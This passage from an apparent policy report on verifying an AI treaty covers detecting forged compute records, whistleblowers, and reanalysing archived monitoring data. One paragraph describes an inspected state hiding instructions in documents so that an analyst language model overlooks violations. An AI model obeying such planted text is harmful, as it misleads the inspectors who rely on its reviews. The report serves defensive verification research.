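Older fabrications often failed simple statistical tests. In many genuine accounts, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, but people who make up figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly. They also forget that related quantities change together, so a log might show the chips at full load on a day when the cooling system hardly ran. Inspectors who keep old recordings can detect replayed data by searching for an exact match.

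A program trained on genuine records reproduces their digit patterns, random variation and links between quantities without copying any one record. A simulation can do the same. Mummah and colleagues built software that follows nuclear material through a simulated country day by day, including working weeks and irregular deliveries, and writes the results as reports in the IAEA's format. They built it to help inspectors, because genuine reports are so confidential that researchers have none to train a detector on. In one simulation, a major disruption at a fuel plant raised the anomaly score until normal operations resumed. A government with its own genuine records could presumably make a more faithful simulation than outside researchers can.

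The more closely invented records resemble genuine ones, the less any statistical test can distinguish them. Let d be the largest difference between genuine and invented records in how often any feature, or combination of features, appears. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most d. If d is 0.1%, a detector that flags 1% of genuine records will catch at most 1.1% of invented ones.

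Large volumes of data help inspectors, because small differences between fake and genuine records add up. With n independent records, the limit on how far the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate rises from d to 1 − (1 − d)^n. For 1,000 records and the same d, that gap could be up to 63 percentage points. Inspectors would reach the limit only if they knew exactly how the fakes differed from genuine records, so in practice they would do worse. Still, a log of every chip's activity is riskier to fake than a monthly total, though it also reveals more about an honest operator's business.

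There are few measured results on synthetic records. The closest come from the SciCheck study described earlier, in which statistical detectors failed to recognise fabricated training runs. A similar test for people would give experienced analysts a mix of genuine and generated declarations and count their mistakes. Outside researchers cannot do this with nuclear reports because they have no access to genuine ones, but the IAEA could do it internally. An AI inspectorate could run the same test before relying on anyone's ability to recognise a fake.

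### Language models as analysts

Language models could read far more of a state's paperwork than human analysts can, and look for contradictions across languages and file types. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) note in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* that the IAEA's searches of scientific papers find only documents containing the exact terms an analyst typed. A language model can recognise the same subject in different words. They also describe a way to reduce invented answers, in which the software first retrieves relevant passages from a trusted library and the model answers from those, so an analyst can check the source.

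Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked an assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, three nuclear questions, each worded three ways. When asked for the stiffness of an alloy used in reactors, it answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All are reasonable at room temperature, but it didn't mention in any of the answers that stiffness depends on temperature and falls to 125.5 gigapascals at about 1,090°C. The assistant named temperature only when the researchers asked which factor mattered most.

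Another question was how stress affects the time control room operators take to act. All three answers said it slows them down, and none mentioned that some kinds of acute stress speed people up and cause more errors. Asking a model several times will therefore expose unstable answers, but not an omission it makes every time. Lybeck and colleagues also cite rates of invented content of 1.5% for GPT-4o and up to nearly 30% for other models of the time. At 1.5%, about 150 of every 10,000 document summaries would contain something made up.

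Today's models are far more capable, but the Epoch AI tests described earlier suggest that inspectors would still have to check the models' work. Some difficulties also come from the documents themselves. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, an Argonne National Laboratory study, examined how well models extract locations from public text. Shared place names, vague descriptions and misinformation all reduced accuracy, and the researchers added authoritative geographical data to make the results more reliable.

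Even a model that read every document without error would repeat the false claims in a well-falsified one. The inspected state also writes much of what the model reads, and could hide instructions in the text to make the model overlook something. The adaptive attacks on language models discussed earlier suggest that filters alone would not reliably stop this. Inspectors can limit the damage by not letting the model close cases and by having people read a random sample of the files it clears.

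A simpler way to defeat the analysts is to flood them with fake articles. An analyst who has an hour a day and spends 30 seconds on each item can check 120 items. If AI-written articles raised the daily flow to 1,200, the analyst would have to trust the software's ranking for nine items in ten. Parada and colleagues report that the IAEA already regards fake information in open sources as a risk. AI probably helps the forger more at first, because producing another plausible article costs almost nothing, while checking one takes time. The advantage shrinks when inspectors give little weight to any claim they cannot trace to an independent source.

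### Seals, trusted sensors and surprise visits

Inspectors do not have to recognise a fake record if they can check the thing it describes. In the simplest example, they close a container or a rack of servers with a seal whose unique features they have recorded. Anyone who opens it has to break the seal or forge a new one, and a convincing log entry doesn't help with either. AI might help design a forgery, but the cheater would still have to make it by hand, at the site, without leaving marks.

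Trusted sensors protect readings in a similar way. A camera in a tamper-evident case can sign each picture with a secret key and add the time and a running number. A replayed picture has an old number, and a generated one has no valid signature, however realistic it looks. To fake a picture, the host has to defeat the hardware by extracting the key, opening the case unnoticed or tampering with the camera before installation, so inspectors have to examine the equipment. The host also has to accept that the equipment does not spy.

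A signature proves only that the camera took the picture. The host could still stage a false scene, much as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly set out replica servers for inspectors. A second sensor that measures something else makes staging harder. Replicas that look right on camera would also have to draw power and give off heat.

Surprise visits work because a record has to match the site on a day the cheater did not choose. Suppose a state removes 390 H100s from a declared site for two months, long enough for the illegal run, and then returns them. If inspectors come on a fixed date every three months, the state can do this between visits without risk. If they come on random days, the chance that at least one visit falls within the two months is 52% with four visits a year and 89% with twelve. These figures assume that inspectors notice the missing chips every time, which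 would take a full count or a large random sample, and that the state lets them in before anyone can bring the chips back.

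## Insiders, and projects that need fewer of them

Inspectors can make a surprise visit only to a place they know about. Satellites and electricity meters may miss a hidden site, but the people who work there know where it is, and some of them know what it is for and who ordered it. An informant can reveal this however well the site is disguised. Intent is particularly hard to learn any other way, since a chip missing from a register could mean a secret project or a clerical error. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban on certain AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects.

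### What defectors revealed

In 1974, two years after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Satellites could photograph the factories but not what was growing in the fermenters. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Biopreparat's former deputy director confirmed this after reaching the United States in 1992.

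Iraq enriched uranium before the 1991 Gulf War with huge electromagnets, a method that other countries had long abandoned. Coalition forces bombed the main site without knowing what it was for. After an Iraqi defector explained the method, inspectors tracked down the magnets and photographed them on lorries leaving a military base. Foreign governments had known about Israel's Dimona reactor for decades, but American visitors in the 1960s did not find the site's underground plutonium plant. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986.

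In all three countries, outsiders had seen the buildings and misjudged what was inside. But informants can lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile germ-weapon factories, and the US government presented it to the United Nations as fact. Inspectors therefore have to check an informant's story against other evidence.

### How many people can keep a secret

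If each of the N people who know about a project has the same probability q of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do, the project stays secret for that year with probability (1 − q)^N. If q is 0.2%, a project of 1,000 people has a 13.5% chance of staying secret for the year, and a project of 50 has a 90% chance. The table also includes the numbers of contributors that Baker and colleagues counted in the papers describing three well-known AI models.

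| People who know | Comparable to | Silent for one year | Silent for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A small covert team | 90% | 74% |
| 287 | GPT-4, without Microsoft's staff | 56% | 18% |
| 529 | Llama 3 | 35% | 4% |
| 1,000 | A large covert project | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,254 | Gemini | 8% | Under 0.1% |

The 0.2% rate is only an illustration, and the Soviet case suggests that it could be far too high. Biopreparat ran for 15 years before Pasechnik left. If it employed 15,000 people on average, that is 225,000 person-years, and at 0.2% a year about 450 people would have reported it. Pasechnik's was the first account to reveal the programme's scale, which implies a rate of about one in 225,000. At that rate, a project of 1,000 people would have a 99.6% chance of going a year without anyone reporting it. Pasechnik defected during a trip to France, but few Biopreparat employees could travel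 abroad, and most knew only their own part of the work.

AI researchers in open countries are probably much more likely to talk, but nobody has measured how often people on a secret AI project do. *Additional research for plan a*, which lists open questions about a scenario for slowing AI development, calls its model of covert projects a best guess and says that many members of its team had different intuitions.

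The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but a project's staff share recruiters, guards and loyalties. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state vetted everyone carefully and q is 0.02%, and a 50% chance that it didn't and q is 0.38%. The average is still 0.2%, but the chance that 1,000 people stay silent for a year rises from 13.5% to 42%. One person's decision can also change what colleagues do. An arrest may frighten them into silence, and a resignation may encourage them to speak.

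The value of q also varies between people and over time. An engineer may understand the whole violation, while an accountant sees only an odd invoice. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. People who have kept quiet for several years may therefore be unlikely to report. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, which in a secret government project would warn the cheater instead of the inspectors. The study covers only well-known cases in which somebody reported, so it cannot show how many people knew about similar wrongdoing and said nothing.

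### Fewer researchers, but still builders

AI could reduce N by doing the work of people who would otherwise know the secret. Scher reports that the leading AI companies are working to automate what their engineers and researchers do. People are still important to this work, but Scher expects that to change substantially within several years. IFP, an American think tank, also finds empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers the consequences less well understood.

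Such progress would let fewer people do a given amount of research. But it may not let a leading laboratory run with 50 people, because a company whose engineers produce more code may attempt more projects instead of employing fewer engineers. A covert project would also need a sufficiently capable model and the chips to run it. Scher expects that once AI can do the research, computing power will be the only essential input. A cheater would then replace researchers, who might reveal the project, with chips, which it would have to obtain and power.

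Baker and colleagues expect that data centres may still need people to build and maintain them even if AI can do all the engineers' work. The number of people depends on the size of the site. The 260 chips needed for the illegal run calculated earlier would fit in 33 servers, which a handful of technicians could install. A site with 100,000 chips needs 12,500 servers, a substation, cooling equipment and construction crews.

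Suppose a large project has 300 researchers and 700 builders, technicians and suppliers, and each person has a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a given year (q = 0.2%). If AI replaces nine-tenths of the researchers, 730 people remain, and the chance that nobody exposes the project that year rises from 13.5% to 23%. The same change would shrink a small project with 40 researchers and 10 technicians to 14 people, and raise its chance of going unexposed from 90% to 97%. Automation therefore does little to hide a very large project, and small projects were already hard to expose this way.

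Under a treaty with a chip register, builders can give inspectors a useful tip even if they don't know what the computers are for. A report of racks of AI chips at an unregistered address is enough for inspectors to act on.

Disguising a violation also takes people, and Baker and colleagues point out that an attempt to defeat a technical check creates more potential informants. Tampering with chips, for example, may take specialists in hardware security. An academic they interviewed put the number of such researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students. If AI becomes able to do this work, cheaters will need fewer specialists.

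Secret research into better algorithms is likely to be the hardest project to expose, because it can start with very few people and chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Developers still need larger experiments to learn which ideas work at full scale, and those experiments give inspectors another chance to notice the project.

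### Watching the staff, and helping them talk

AI can also lower q by making it more dangerous to talk. Security services have long collected more recordings than their staff could examine. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, explains in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI can search these recordings, recognise faces and pick out a brief encounter with a suspected spy. Because the recordings are kept, investigators can also check months later whom a suspect met. Inside a secret project, software could read every message and log every file an employee opens.

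Mulligan sees limits to this, because no security service can investigate every ordinary act that might conceal a message. But even a modest effect would matter. If surveillance halved q and automation halved the staff of a 1,000-person project, the expected number of reports would fall from two a year to one every two years. The chance of a year with no reports would rise from 13.5% to 61%.

Informants can also use AI. A model on a private computer could translate a report, explain whether what someone has seen breaks the rules, or remove details that would identify the writer. Asking a chatbot that the employer or the government monitors would be dangerous. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether such help makes people more willing to report, and their motives may matter more than the help. In Beri and Baker's cases, at least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons,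 and Mulligan notes that many people who work on AI have doubts about what they are building.

The clearest benefit for inspectors is in sorting tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 people sift those tips, or about 500 to 830 tips each. Software could translate tips, group those about the same site and compare them with chip registers, satellite images and electricity data.

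AI also makes false tips more convincing. Mulligan warns that a fabricator can now generate a plausible career, a steady supply of invented secrets and the documents to support them. A tip about a hidden data centre contains something inspectors can check, such as an address. But the draft treaty described earlier allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and a series of convincing false tips could use them up.

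Better lie detection might help, but researchers differ on whether to recommend developing it. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98%, if 10 of 1,000 interviewees were lying, the system would flag about 10 liars and 20 honest people. Scher suggests funding research into the technology, since even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues stop short of recommending its development because it could be abused.

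Mulligan argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI fills electronic channels with fakes, because a person with access can say which messages are genuine. But Mulligan also accepts that intelligence from human sources will be worth less overall if fewer people have access to secrets, as would happen in an automated project.

### Protection and interviews in an agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective, and both have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors question employees at AI companies, as other inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks, while AI agents search the companies'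 data for possible violations.

Baker and colleagues describe how such interviews might work against a state that wants to suppress them. Relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the inspectors secure. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the state could not tell who had reported something. Employees would see their employer's declarations about their work and say whether the declarations were true, so someone could expose a false declaration without knowing that a secret project exists. The two sides would agree in advance on which questions inspectors may ask, to protect unrelated secrets.

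Informants would also need a reason to take the risk. In Beri and Baker's sample, 57% to 67% suffered retaliation and at least 13% received death threats. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI because informants may give up very lucrative careers. They would keep the reward below the full penalty, since otherwise an informant and an employer could stage a violation and split the profit. A government that breaks a treaty may pay no fine, so the treaty would need its own reward fund. The draft treaty also promises asylum to informants and their families, cancels secrecy contracts that would stop them from reporting, and treats retaliation as a violation.

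States that punish disclosure would probably regard much of this as legalized espionage. To them, an offer of asylum looks like an invitation to treason, and a private interview gives a rival a chance to recruit spies. Democracies punish disclosure too. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Limiting what inspectors may ask would answer part of the objection, but no treaty clause can stop a government from quietly threatening an employee's relatives. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room would silence the people inspectors most need to hear from.

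A more open country could object that the arrangement is lopsided. If q is 0.2% in one country and 0.002% in its rival, a project of 1,000 people has a 13.5% chance of a silent year in the first and a 98% chance in the second. Scher also warns that governments could use some of the proposed tools for political repression. For example, software that monitors researchers for inspectors could help a government find out who has been talking to the inspectors.

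The greatest weakness of interviews is that a state will not send the staff of its secret project. But inspectors can look for people who are missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. Scher puts the number of people relevant to leading AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to notice when a group of them stops publishing or changes jobs. This clue will become less useful if AI does the research, because no researchers will have to disappear.

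Inspectors may get more help from people the cheating state cannot easily threaten. Baker and colleagues include suppliers' staff among those who would know about an undeclared site, and some suppliers will be in other countries. A foreign engineer who services cooling equipment may know only that an unlisted building needs an unusual amount of it, but that could be enough for inspectors to know where to look.

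## Reanalysing old monitoring data with better tools

Stored monitoring data can expose a violation years later, as an informant can, because inspectors can reanalyse old samples or data with better methods. A cheater can practise only against detectors that already exist, and can't improve the disguise once inspectors have a recording.

Suppose today's detector has a 30% chance of catching a disguised training run. Inspectors keep the recordings and run better detectors on them after three, six and nine years, and each has a 20% chance of catching a run that the earlier ones missed. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances in each round, the chance of eventual discovery is:

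1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

In the example this is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, more than twice the chance of catching the run at the time.

Multiplying the chances this way is too optimistic if each figure comes from separate tests on fresh cases, because here all the detectors examine the same recording. If the sensor never captured a trace of the violation, no later software will find one. Suppose 40% of disguised runs leave no usable trace. To keep the same average success rates on fresh cases, the first detector must catch half of the runs that do leave a trace, and each later detector a third of them. The chance of eventual discovery then falls to 51%, and no number of retests can raise it above 60%. Later detectors may also miss the same runs as earlier ones because they rely on the same clues.

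Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements show that later analysis depends heavily on what data inspectors keep. The rule they added to catch light fine-tuning relies on a brief drop in power, so inspectors who had stored only five-second averages could not have used it.

### Stored samples from the Olympics

Doping control provides the fullest record of reanalysis. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored all samples from its Games since Athens in 2004. Laboratories could retest them for up to eight years, and the World Anti-Doping Code extended the limit to ten for samples collected from 2015 onwards. *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (Wassong, 2026) compares the athletes caught during each Games with those caught by retests.

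| Games | Samples tested | Caught at the time | Retested | Caught by retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 |
| Rio 2016 | 4,882 | 6 | No final figure | 11 positive findings by March 2026 |

Wassong gives 54 retest cases for Beijing. The table uses the 65 that the IOC announced in 2017, and *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*, by Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues, gives the same count. By either count, retests caught about ten times as many athletes as the original tests. The London cases alone led the IOC to withdraw 31 medals, according to *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) by the International Testing Agency (ITA), which took over the programme in 2018.

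About 2.7% of the retested London samples led to a violation, but this is a poor estimate of how many athletes doped, because the IOC and ITA chose samples partly by sport, country and intelligence. Weightlifting was one of the worst affected sports. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* reports that 515 weightlifters competed in Beijing and London, and retests caught 61 of them.

Most of these cases came to light because chemists identified long-term metabolites, breakdown products of steroids that remain in urine for longer. The athletes had stopped taking steroids early enough for their bodies to clear the substances that laboratories could detect at the time. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues found traces of steroids in 90% of the samples that failed retests, and two drugs made up 79% of all the substances detected. An earlier round of retests, six months after Beijing, used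 a new test for CERA, a drug that boosts red blood cells. Six athletes tested positive, two of them medallists.

The results from Rio suggest that retesting is less successful when the first laboratory already had the better method. The Rio laboratory could already use the long-term metabolite test in 2016 (ITA, 2023). ITA (2026) counted only ten positive retests by January, mostly thanks to further technical advances, and ITA (2026) reported one more in March. However, the drop could have other causes. ITA may have retested fewer samples than it did for London, and sports authorities had barred Russia's weightlifters and nearly all its track and field athletes from the Rio Games.

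Retests affected 76 medals from Athens, Beijing and London, and the announcements came an average of 6.8 years after the Games. Scheduling caused some of that delay. The IOC applied improved steroid tests to Athens samples in 2012, but did not begin its main retesting programme for Beijing until shortly before the Rio Games in 2016. The ITA reports that in September 2026 a sports tribunal annulled a Belarusian wrestler's fifteenth place at Rio, just over ten years after testers had collected the sample.

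### A disputed nuclear test

A recent case from nuclear monitoring is a closer parallel, and it shows how reanalysis can fail to settle an accusation. On February 6, 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the American evidence included a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site. China denied the accusation.

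The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors nuclear testing, said on the day of the accusation that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. CTBTO (2026) gave more detail on February 17, after an American official had named the time of the alleged test. Its stations had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, both far smaller than a 500-tonne explosion, the smallest the network can reliably identify. The organisation could not confidently determine their cause from those data alone.

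Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told Brumfiel that the relative strengths of different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could not confirm or rule out a test. An explosion that produced it would have been equivalent to perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT, or to hundreds or more if China had muffled the blast in a large cavity.

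In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) revisited the American claim by reprocessing the network's data for June 21–23. The method, waveform cross-correlation, searches for signals that resemble recordings of earlier events. Two events in nearly the same place produce similar waves, so the software can find signals too weak to detect by strength alone. Using 76 earlier events as templates, Kitov found 30 candidate events in the region, 12 of them on June 22. The official bulletin listed one event there for all three days.

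Most of the candidate events were in places with a history of activity, and 20 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining. Analysts have not reviewed them. Kitov does not identify any as a nuclear test, or say whether any matches the two signals that the CTBTO described. The more sensitive method therefore mainly added events that still need to be explained. It also works best near places with a good template, but a state might choose a new location for a secret test.

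In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared archived images of one tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. But few commercial images from those months exist, and a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible sign. An inspection might once have settled the question, but the treaty that would allow one is not in force. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, concludes that the elapsed time and the lack of inspections make the dispute hard to resolve objectively.

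Seismologists have also reanalysed a possible North Korean test on May 12, 2010. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence for the 12 May 2010* uses machine learning to build a set of known earthquakes and explosions, which it checks against satellite images. It places the event within 2 kilometres of North Korea's 2009 test and classifies it as a small explosion. Other seismologists had concluded from old recordings that it was more likely an earthquake. Better tools have narrowed the disagreement to a few faint signals, but they can't supply recordings from places that had no station at the time.

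### Film, sheep and Soviet telegrams

Old images become far more useful once someone knows where to look. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the United States later described as a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Analysts then searched a commercial archive and found the building in a picture from September 2003. The picture had been on sale for years, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies had known it mattered.

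Old film can also show things that its makers weren't looking for. American Corona satellites photographed much of the world between 1960 and 1972, mainly to watch Soviet and Chinese weapons. In 2023 archaeologists reported using this and later spy film to find 396 unrecorded Roman-era forts in Syria and Iraq, some of which have since disappeared under fields and reservoirs. Software could also search such archives for undeclared construction.

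Environmental traces vary in how long they last. The IAEA keeps some of the dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces at nuclear sites, and uranium particles in it will still be measurable decades later. Other traces vanish quickly. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, typical of a nuclear explosion, but a White House panel doubted that it was one. Nearly 40 years later, Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright re-examined the evidence and concluded that it was a nuclear test. Their evidence included radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so they had to rely on measurements from 1979.

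A chip retains almost no physical trace of a finished calculation, so inspectors studying past computing can reanalyse only what somebody recorded at the time.

The Venona project shows what patient work on stored messages can achieve. In 1943, the US Army began studying encrypted Soviet telegrams it had collected. The encryption would have been unbreakable if the Soviet Union had used each key page only once, but its code-makers had printed thousands of duplicates in 1942. Codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages before the project closed in 1980. A Soviet agent revealed the work in the 1940s and the Soviet Union changed its procedures, but the Americans could still study the telegrams they already had.

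Many of the discoveries came too late to prevent the damage. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb in 1945, and Venona helped to expose him in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test. The messages also identified another physicist, Theodore Hall, whom the United States never prosecuted, partly because a trial would have revealed the codebreaking.

### An old question that AI answered

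AI has already solved one long-standing puzzle of this kind. American elliptic-curve standards, which protect a large share of internet traffic, use curves computed from starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 but didn't explain where they came from, and some cryptographers suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. People had searched for a joke phrase that an agency employee remembered using to make the seeds.

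In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found where the seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

This case is easier to settle than a treaty dispute because the seeds were public and exact, and anyone can check the answer by running the generator and comparing its output. An interpretation of a faint seismic signal can't be proved this way. The discovery also made wrongdoing less plausible, so honest states can also gain from reanalysis.

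It also suggests a way to detect forged records. A cheater who invents power readings has to add realistic random variation. If the software produces that variation with a simple random number generator that takes its starting value from the clock, inspectors might later reconstruct it and prove the forgery. If the clock counts seconds, there are only about 32 million possible starting values in a year. A careful cheater can avoid this by using a better source of randomness, which takes almost no effort, but may not have thought of it when making the records.

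### Which data to keep

Some of the recordings discussed earlier cost far more to store than others. The table is based on a site with 100,000 chips, two to four bytes per reading, and hard drives at $20 a terabyte, without compression or backups.

| Recording | Readings per second | Data in one year | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the whole site | 2 | 0.25 gigabytes | Under $1 |
| Nine telemetry readings from every chip | 9 per chip | 110 terabytes | $2,300 |
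| Slower current probe on every chip | 38,000 per chip | 240,000 terabytes | $5 million |
| Fast current probe on every chip | 10 million per chip | 63 million terabytes | $1.3 billion |

Inspectors could easily keep the first two for every declared site. For the probes, they could record a random 1% of the chips, which would cut the storage cost for the slower probe to about $50,000 a year. If a hidden run used 260 of the 100,000 chips, the sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. A recording from a single chip may not reveal the whole run, but it could justify a closer look at the others.

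The archive should also include data from outside declared sites. If inspectors discover a hidden site in 2030, old satellite images could show when construction began, and old electricity readings could show when the chips started running. Shipping records and chip registers could help trace the suppliers. These records don't have to reveal the violation on their own, because inspectors who have found the site know where to search.

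### Who holds the archive

An archive is useless if the cheater can replace its contents. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials swapped athletes' urine for clean urine collected months earlier. Wassong notes that whistleblowers and journalists, rather than laboratory tests, exposed Russia's doping programme. Investigators later found scratches on the bottle caps and implausible salt levels in some samples.

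A second copy of the data can expose tampering. In January 2019 Russia gave the World Anti-Doping Agency the database of its Moscow laboratory. The agency had an earlier copy from a whistleblower, and comparing the two showed that someone had deleted and altered results. A treaty could provide for a second copy from the start.

For AI, inspectors would rely mainly on signed sensor readings and the cryptographic commitments described earlier to check that old recordings hadn't been altered. The operator could keep the bulky recordings while several governments held the hashes, so that any later change could be detected. Holding the hashes in several places also protects against advances in codebreaking. Someone who learned in 2035 how to forge a signature from 2026 still could not insert a new hash into lists that other governments had held since 2026.

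The operator could still destroy the recordings, so the agreement would have to treat any unexplained loss as serious. It would be safer to keep an encrypted copy in a neutral country and divide the key among the inspectors, the inspected state and the host, so that any two of them could decrypt it together. The inspectors could then examine the recordings over the inspected state's objections, but only if the host considered the examination proper.

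Reanalysis also eases the dilemma over whether to disclose a detector. Inspectors can show the state a new detector after the recordings are fixed, when the state can no longer use what it learns to change them. The detector could run in a sealed cluster that releases only a list of suspicious periods. It would be less effective against future violations once the state had seen it, so inspectors should run it on the whole archive before disclosing it.

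### How long to keep it

Illegal training runs probably do most of their harm early. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual improvement in efficiency. At that rate, work that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^22 in five years. A model that gives a state a large lead in 2027 might be ordinary by 2032, unless the treaty had slowed progress or the state had already used its lead.

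That is a reason to reanalyse the data often in the first two or three years, while inspectors still have the detailed recordings. They could then delete most of these recordings and keep a random sample for ten years, along with the telemetry and site meter readings. They should keep records of who owned each chip for as long as the chip lasts. Unlike a urine sample, a digital recording is not used up by testing, so inspectors can apply each new detector as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for a major advance.

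With a fixed deletion date, a cheater knows how long the disguise must last, and inspectors may rush their final tests as the date approaches. But without one, states would have to accept that their rivals could study today's operations with any tool invented later. Daley's warning about what future systems could extract from stored data applies fully here. Even an encrypted archive could become readable if its encryption failed, so the most sensitive recordings should stay inside the inspected state.

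Searching the same data repeatedly also produces more false alarms. If inspectors run four detectors on 10,000 recordings from honest operators, and each detector wrongly flags 1% of them independently of the others, about 390 recordings will be flagged at least once. Alarms from old data are harder to clear, because the staff may have left and the operator may have scrapped the chips. Athletes who fail a drug test can ask a laboratory to test a second bottle of the same sample. An accused operator needs something similar, such as sealed logs that let inspectors re-run the declared work.

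### Whether late discovery deters

The Olympic record gives reason to doubt that retesting deters cheats. Athletes have known since 2004 that laboratories might retest their samples, and retests from the 2008 Beijing Games caught two medallists within months. Yet 28 medallists at the 2012 London Games doped and later failed retests, as Kolliari-Turner and colleagues point out. Retesting may have deterred other athletes, but nobody can count them.

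Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, simulated athletes who weigh the rewards of doping against the risk of punishment. Retesting more samples and storing them for longer both reduced doping, with diminishing returns. The effect was small. The equation they fitted to the results predicts that retesting nine samples per competition and storing them for nine periods would cut the share of athletes who dope from about 45% to 42%. The equation does not match their baseline simulation, in which 26% doped, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

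Delay weakens a penalty because leaders care less about distant consequences and may be out of office when they arrive. By the gain/(gain + penalty) rule described earlier, a 33% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is immediate and twice the gain. If discovery takes seven years and the government discounts future penalties by 20% a year, the same penalty counts for only 0.42 times the gain, and the required chance rises to 70%.

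The IOC can take back a medal, but a state would keep whatever it learned from an illegal model. A treaty would therefore need penalties that still matter years later, such as a lower limit on the violator's chips, more intrusive inspections or the shutdown of any systems built with the model. Discovery could also help inspectors find other sites that the same suppliers and officials had set up. These consequences matter most if the state is still cheating, and least if one secret run has already given it the military advantage it wanted.

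A government that expects reanalysis will also try to leave less evidence. It can avoid monitored sites or arrange for sensors to fail at convenient times. If accidental faults lose 0.5% of the recordings from a site with 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to having no recordings from 500 chips, more than enough to hide a training run on 260 chips. But accidental faults should be scattered across the site and soon repaired, whereas a training run needs the same group of chips for months. Inspectors should therefore keep a record of every gap, including those that seemed accidental at the time.

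## What malware, spam, fraud and doping control show

Spammers, virus writers, fraudsters and doping athletes have spent decades adapting to detectors, much as a treaty cheater would. No AI treaty has a track record yet, so these contests can help estimate how well inspectors would do against cheaters. Detectors have done very well in some contests and badly in others, so the estimate depends heavily on which one a treaty most resembles.

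### Spam

The first spam filters looked for particular words and known senders. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a better method in *A Plan for Spam*. His filter counted how often each word appeared in a person's spam and in their ordinary mail, and used the counts to calculate the probability that a new message was spam. It missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and marked no ordinary mail as spam.

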